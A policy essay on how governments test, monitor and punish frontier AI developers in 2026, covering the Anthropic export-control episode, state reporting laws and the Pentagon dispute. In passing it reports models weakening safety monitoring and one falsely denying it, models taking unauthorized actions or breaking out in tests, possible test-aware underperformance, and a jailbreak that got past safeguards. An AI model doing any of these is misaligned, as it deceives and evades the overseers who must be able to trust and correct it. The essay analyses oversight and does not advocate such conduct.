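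The test covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its own developer, might pass easily. The government also sees only the models that developers bring to it. Within those limits, it can probably judge well, because the NSA employs many skilled hackers. The expertise gap between officials and developers is likely to be smaller in cybersecurity than in any other part of AI risk.

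Outsiders can't tell how well this works because the agencies did not publish the testing framework they completed in August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published in Defense One that month, reported that the White House and the companies were working out secret safety measures and that lawmakers had called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". There is a case for some secrecy, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them, and attackers could also learn from them.

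The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It also found no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centers can work on classified material, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they depend on Pentagon funding, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

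CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, covers more than hacking but has far less support. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it, ABC News reported, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. Even OpenAI, whose models it tests, asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

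CAISSI's entire annual budget of $10 million would pay only two standout AI researchers at $5 million each. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, 4,000 times that budget. A tester can test a model for less than it costs to build one, but it has to hire people whom the developers also want to hire.

The planned move of three senior CAISI officials to the White House could help or harm the center's work. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. The three would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Their warnings might reach decision-makers faster, but this White House is known to favor quick releases. By Bawn's reasoning, Congress should therefore pay close attention if the center calls a model dangerous, and give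 less weight to a finding that one is safe.

Ending public reports does more damage. ABC News compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets standards. Unlike a private report to the White House, published data lets a rival manufacturer, a university or an insurer find mistakes in the government's test and gives them something specific to complain about. Publishing the findings of government inspections therefore also improves oversight that relies on outside complaints.

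### A government that can measure for itself

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. The British government says the institute's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025). The institute is still small beside the leading developers, which employ thousands of people. It can't order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on cooperation. It reports that Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, all include commitments to work with it.

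On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published the results of testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Most such networks contain weaknesses that the designers planted for the model to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers of Zero Energy planted no way in and had security specialists review the design. The models had to find and exploit a route by themselves.

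GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate the newer models "Critical" for cyber risk. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

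This test didn't require ministers to take OpenAI's word or to understand how the model broke in. The model either took over the network or it didn't, much as a missile either hits its target or misses. But testers can make such a test too easy. Thesis9 notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. An official would need someone able to judge how much the error mattered.

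A model's failure on a test is much harder to interpret than its success. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have recognized the test and held back. The institute's tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. The institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, so its results don't show what a member of the public could do with the same models. Disabling those safeguards normally requires the developer's cooperation.

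Government tests can themselves cause accidents. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that a model had taken unauthorized actions during a routine exercise, in which the institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. It has since tightened the security of its tests. But the tests examine only models, so even very good ones can't show whether a company's executives ignored a warning or whether anyone searched the records after an accident. Officials can learn that only if the company reports it or someone inside tells them.

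### Duties to report, and people who speak up

Two American states, California and New York, have passed laws to get this information, but only California's is in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
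|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks | No section of its own; the state's general labor law applies |

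SB 53's duty to report applies to "critical safety incidents," which the law defines narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, the theft of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

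On the facts made public, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal meets none of these definitions, because it injured nobody and OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached personal records. So OpenAI could take 84 days to tell Australia without missing any deadline in California. The cases that OpenAI described in October, in which models weakened its safety monitoring and one falsely denied doing so, come closer to meeting the definitions. They count if they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that.

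The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic had records of one intrusion for about three months before it looked at them, so under a rule like this the 15 days would have started in July rather than April. The European Commission doesn't have to wait for a report, because it can evaluate a model itself. California relies more on what developers say, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fine for breaking this rule is an example of Lupia and McCubbins's penalty for lying, but its $1 million maximum makes it weak.

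The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is useful because several of the 2026 incidents involved models that were not yet on sale. But the office mainly coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods, so it may struggle to tell a thorough assessment from a thin one, and outsiders can't help because the summaries are confidential. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but only if they notice them, and Services Australia apparently didn't notice the intrusion into its own portal.

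Employees are often better placed than officials to notice problems. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting that they reasonably believe the company is creating a substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on its response.

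The whistleblower protection leaves out people who might know a lot about safety problems. An engineer who works on making a model faster might see a weak safety test without being responsible for safety. Staff at an outside testing company, such as Irregular in Anthropic's case, are not the developer's employees. Other employment laws may protect some of these people, but a worried engineer would have to find that out before speaking up. Whistleblowers also can't reveal what nobody in the company has noticed. Insiders could have told officials about the security warnings OpenAI was reportedly ignoring, but not about the three intrusions in Anthropic's unread records.

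Protecting whistleblowers also makes their warnings a little less informative. When speaking up can end a career, only people who are very sure, or very angry, will do it. When the law protects them, more people with real concerns come forward, along with more who are mistaken. Suppose developers release 1,000 models and updates, of which 20 are dangerous in ways that the developers have not disclosed. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

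| | True alarms, from 20 dangerous releases | False alarms, from 980 safe ones | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up can end a career | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| The law protects people who speak up | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| The law protects them, and a tester who is right nine times in ten checks each alarm | 14 | 5 | 74% |

Protection exposes six more dangerous releases, but three in four alarms are now false. An official who can't tell which are which will either investigate all 65 alarms or start ignoring them, and acting on the false ones would weaken the deterrent. The tester dismisses 44 of the false alarms, but also two of the true ones.

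Fire alarms reduce how much officials need to inspect, but the government still needs someone on its side who can inspect. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government. The NSA could probably check a report about hacking, but the obvious place to send one about a biological weapon would be CAISI, which is much less well equipped to check it.

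## What happens when a government punishes a developer?

Catching a developer breaking the rules deters it only if officials are willing to punish it, and punishing it can harm them too. Presidents have had the same problem with generals. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur in 1951, but Colin Powell kept his job after resisting Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

### When presidents punish generals

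Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared these two cases in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* because they saw little doubt that both generals had been insubordinate. Something other than guilt must explain why only one was punished. They point to how much the issue mattered to the president and whether the military supported the punishment.

In Korea the issue was whether to risk a much larger war. In March 1951, while Truman was preparing to propose a ceasefire, MacArthur issued a statement threatening to carry the war into China. Less than two weeks later, the Republican leader in the House read out a letter in which MacArthur criticized the administration's strategy. Truman consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff before firing MacArthur, and they agreed that he should go. MacArthur came home to parades, but the chiefs defended the president's strategy at Senate hearings, so Truman's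 critics couldn't present the dispute as one between soldiers and politicians. Truman also had a good replacement in Matthew Ridgway, who was already commanding the ground forces in Korea.

Clinton had none of these advantages. The Joint Chiefs agreed with Powell, and so did Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Any general Clinton promoted in Powell's place would probably have given him the same advice. Clinton had won the election mainly on the economy, and Powell's term ended that September anyway, so waiting would do less political damage than firing him.

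Truman had both a vital issue and the chiefs' support, while Clinton had neither, so these two cases can't separate the effects of the two factors. Powell's guilt is also more debatable than MacArthur's, because he was partly giving advice on a policy that the president had not yet ordered. But it is plausible that support matters, and a president may not need much of it. According to Swain, most of the army's field commanders sympathized with MacArthur. Truman needed the support of only the few officers whom Congress would call to testify.

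A government that punishes an AI developer would want similar support from rival companies, large customers and independent experts. In June 2026, some companies supported the Trump administration, but a great many security experts opposed it.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release.

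Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut the company off quickly when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

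The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, that Amazon researchers had found one in Fable.

The two sides describe the next day differently, though both accounts could be true. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic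 had switched both models off for everyone.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

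David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's main reason in a post on X. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Other officials complained to Axios about the company's attitude, and one source suggested that an "attitude fix" might be the solution if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak.

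Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), objecting that the letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As far as it could tell, someone had asked the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that nobody could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

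Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for something similar in an essay days earlier, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favoritism.

### Who raised the alarm?

The first reports of Amazon's role relied on anonymous sources. The Information, a technology news site, reported Jassy's concerns on June 13. A Reuters story, published by Arab News as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, cited its own source, but Amazon would not confirm that it had spoken to officials about the models. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers.

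Accounts of Jassy's conversations still rest on unnamed sources, though several news organizations obtained them independently. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. It also remains unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or at the government's request. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it didn't name, had also called officials.

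Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so Amazon's warning was costly in Lupia and McCubbins's sense, and officials had good reason to think it sincere. Amazon's interests were mixed, though, because it also sells its own AI models, and even a sincere warning can exaggerate the danger. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other developers' models, but the government acted against only one of them.

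### What each side gave up

Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

Anthropic never conceded that the jailbreak in Amazon's report was serious, but it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognize the technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

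The government accepted a safeguard that can still fail. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials had demanded guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI (as CAISSI was then called) examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If the old ones were already that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to come off the market.

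But the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Commerce's letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping them.

### Enforcement or error?

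The government has a reasonable case. Anthropic itself had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus remarks that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Officials say they asked before they gave an order. They could also reverse the order, but they could not undo a major cyberattack.

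They later gained some support in August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions. This was a reason to worry about the model, though a different one from the jailbreak.

The case that officials made a mistake rests on Anthropic's comparison of Fable with other models. Anthropic gave them the same tasks and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these findings are right, removing Fable barely reduced what attackers could do. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

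Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought officials had misunderstood it. Defenders look for security holes in software and write code to prove they are real, which is also how an attack begins. An official who knew only that a model had produced attack code would naturally be alarmed. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that rules go wrong when too few experts advise on how similar defense and attack are.

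The government had people who knew better or could have found out, including the NSA's hackers. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had raised concerns themselves. But only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review took place because the law required none. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had analyzed the risk, he said that was CAISI's job. The decision-makers' lack of expertise probably mattered less than their haste, which left the experts little time to correct them.

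The order was also poorly suited to the danger. American criminals could use the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and a ban on foreigners would have left them free to do so if Anthropic had been able to tell which customers were foreign. Commerce seems to have used export controls because they were the fastest tool available. Sound enforcement would have meant demanding the report, asking CAISI to compare Fable with other models, and perhaps pausing public access for a few days. The evidence officials are known to have had justified those steps, but not an open-ended ban.

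The legal basis was doubtful too. Rozenshtein thought Commerce's authority was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but covered every foreigner. Export rules usually apply when someone hands over the technology itself, such as source code, but a Fable user only sends questions and receives answers. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

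### What the punishment taught other developers

Truman's dismissal of MacArthur was a warning to every other general, and the June order seems to have had a similar effect on AI developers. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person told Axios. Kessler reminded Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they stay out of the supposedly voluntary testing process. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

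It is less clear what behavior the order deterred. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and, by its account, had permission to go ahead. If a company can do this and still lose its product within an afternoon, cooperation offers little protection. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Developers may conclude that the safest course is to stay on good terms with the administration, which has little to do with making safe models. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned whether security was the real motive, since the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls.

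The government could withstand the effects of punishing Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. The Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The NSA was in a weaker position. It had been using an earlier Mythos model in April despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company, and Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 under the June order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. Federal agencies were among the first users to get Mythos 5 back, which suggests that they had wanted it back.

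Anthropic also had reasons to settle. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, and the government's power to switch off its best products was a serious risk for investors. The damage didn't last. In November the company held the largest public offering on record, the Associated Press reported.

### Slower punishments

European officials have had more formal powers since August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, over a thousand times the maximum for one violation in California.

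The Commission is moving slowly. OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission has to show that a company broke the Act intentionally or negligently, tell the company its preliminary findings, and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's case may fail before it can impose one. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the models broke out.

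In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can obtain an order requiring the company to change its conduct, then seek fines if the company breaks it.

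| | US export-control letter | EU AI Act | FTC inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Months, and probably years for a fine | Months or years |
| Proof required | Commerce's own judgement of the risk, which it need not publish | A breach of the Act; for a fine, intent or negligence as well | An unfair or deceptive practice |
| Right of appeal | Very limited | A hearing first, then the EU's courts | The courts |
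| The state's dependence on the firm | High at the NSA, lower at the Pentagon | High if it restricts a model, lower if it only imposes a fine | Low, since the product can stay on sale |

The export-control letter is the only one of these tools fast enough for an emergency, and it has the weakest protection against mistakes. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. A company therefore has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and its product stays off the market during the case.

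The FTC's approach suits officials who know less than the company. To prove deception, they have to show that the company didn't do what it told its customers it was doing, but they don't have to decide how dangerous a model is. They can also subpoena documents that would otherwise stay inside the company. But a developer can protect itself by promising less, as it can in California.

The European Commission can threaten a fine more credibly than a ban. When Fable went offline in June, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it, and French politicians complained about depending on a product that someone else could shut off. European voters would probably be just as unhappy if the Commission shut off a model. A fine punishes the developer without cutting off its customers, but it also leaves a dangerous model on sale.

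The kind of law Anthropic asked for could make the fast tool safer by putting a time limit on it. The law might let officials stop a release for five days on thin evidence, but require them to convince an independent panel with technical staff before extending the stop. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its case against Fable by June 17.

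## May a developer refuse what the government asks?

Anthropic thought the June export order was a mistake but obeyed it within hours. In February 2026, it had refused a Pentagon demand, and it then sued over the punishment. Military officers also receive orders they think are wrong, but they have clearer rules about how to respond than developers do.

### Advise, obey, refuse or leave

An officer who dislikes a policy should first argue against it. If officials insist, he must obey any lawful order, because disobeying one is a crime under American military law. Courts-martial presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one does so at his own risk. The presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Obeying an illegal order is no defense if the soldier knew it was illegal, or if a person of ordinary sense would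 have known. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when American troops killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in 1968. A court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 of them.

The harder case is an order that is lawful but likely to end in disaster. The officer can obey it or try to leave, and scholars disagree about whether he may leave in public protest.

Feaver and Kohn think an officer should not resign in protest. Feaver argued in *Resign in Protest?* (2017) that doing so would cause more harm than most of the problems it might solve. A general who threatens to resign loudly unless the president changes course is bargaining over a decision that belongs to the president. Presidents would learn to pick generals who were unlikely to make trouble, and would get worse advice. Kohn warned in 2002 that discipline would collapse if officers judged each order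 by their own moral systems. Quiet retirement is more acceptable. In 1997, General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, asked to retire early after disagreements with his civilian superiors, and avoided a public protest.

Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, took the other side in *Breaking Ranks* (2010). He argued that officers swear an oath to the Constitution and, like other professionals, can't hand their moral responsibility to a superior. In his view, an officer may have a duty to disobey even a lawful order that would probably do serious harm to the country, the military or his troops, unless the benefits clearly outweigh the harm. Elections, Congress and the courts may all be too slow to prevent that harm. General Harold Johnson, who led the Army during the build-up in Vietnam, considered resigning over how the president was running the war. He stayed because he thought he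 could do more good from inside, and later regretted staying.

Milburn is most persuasive about irreversible harm. But his test relies on the officer's own estimate of the harm, and Douglas MacArthur would have believed he passed it. Feaver and Kohn's rule is safer as long as the civilians giving the orders obey the law.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms. Military users could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons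 attack people without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop uses that broke these limits.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. The lawsuit later made the emails public. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said the limits reflected what Anthropic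 knew about its models and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon replace Claude.

Michael came to see the limits as a claim to a right to approve military actions. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a December 4 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as an offer to be flexible, but a commander would have had to ask a company for permission. Then American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but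 Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The California district court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated the company as essential to it.

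Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk on March 3, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had finished the day before. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

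### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that let him exclude risky suppliers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
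| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | The label is unlawful | The label stands |

The 2010 law addresses the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin held that this means covert acts, which do not include arguing openly about a contract. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. But Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from the company.

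The 2018 law also covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three appeals judges thought Anthropic's control over Claude's behavior fitted that description, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The third, Karen Henderson, objected that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive acts, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

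According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. The two courts disagree, however, about why the government acted. The evidence Lin cites is hard to dismiss, since Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" in his announcement and Michael's memo cited the company's hostility in the press. But the Pentagon had wanted the contract term for months before the dispute became public, so it probably meant both to retaliate against Anthropic and to get the term.

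On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the request's supporters, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

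### Disobedience or a refused sale?

Trump and Hegseth described Anthropic's refusal much as they might have described a general's. Trump wrote that the decision on how to fight belonged to the commander in chief. If a developer is like an officer, Trump has a point. An officer can't agree to obey all lawful orders except two kinds, and an officer who gave interviews about his objections while his superiors were still deciding would be in serious trouble.

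But Anthropic had never joined the chain of command. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits when it first bought Claude, and Anthropic then declined to sign a different contract, which is not the same as disobeying an order. This was also not shirking in Feaver's sense, because Anthropic said openly what it would not do. A company that accepted "all lawful uses" and secretly trained its model to perform badly at surveillance would be shirking, and would be much more dangerous to the Pentagon.

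If a developer is a supplier, it may decline to sell. The Pentagon replies that a supplier of AI, unlike a supplier of trucks, keeps control over its product. Some suppliers do have that kind of control. Elon Musk declined to provide his Starlink satellite internet service in Crimea, which kept Ukrainian forces from using it in a planned attack. When a military relies on such a service, its supplier can block particular operations.

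Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The California district court found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government stopped defending the claim about shutdowns and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

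The appeals court thought that was enough. It reasoned that the Pentagon can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic will decide how to train the new versions it needs. This gives Anthropic some long-term influence, because models soon fall behind if they aren't replaced. But the military could keep using the old version while it found another supplier, so Anthropic has much less than a veto over operations.

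Hidden tampering is a more serious worry because tests can miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have made Anthropic a safer supplier.

The Pentagon has a stronger case when it leaves sabotage out. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a use of AI, but neither can remove Amodei. If officials have a right to be wrong, a company shouldn't be able to narrow the military's lawful choices just because its product has become hard to replace. The limits are also hard to apply in combat. Suppose fifty small boats attack a warship, and software could choose targets faster than the crew. The captain should not have to wonder whether a contract allows it. And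 if every supplier added its own ethical conditions, planners would have to track which ones applied to each weapon or database. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the supplier is critical to a mission. Claude is also built into other contractors' products, so the Pentagon can't remove it just by ending its own contract.

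Anthropic's best argument about autonomous weapons rests on the expertise gap. Anthropic built Claude and believed that it would make lethal mistakes. An engine maker that knows its engine fails above a certain temperature ought to say so, and may refuse to sell it for use above that temperature, without claiming any authority over war. But the argument weakens as the models become more reliable, and an air force might reasonably decide to run the engine above that temperature in an emergency.

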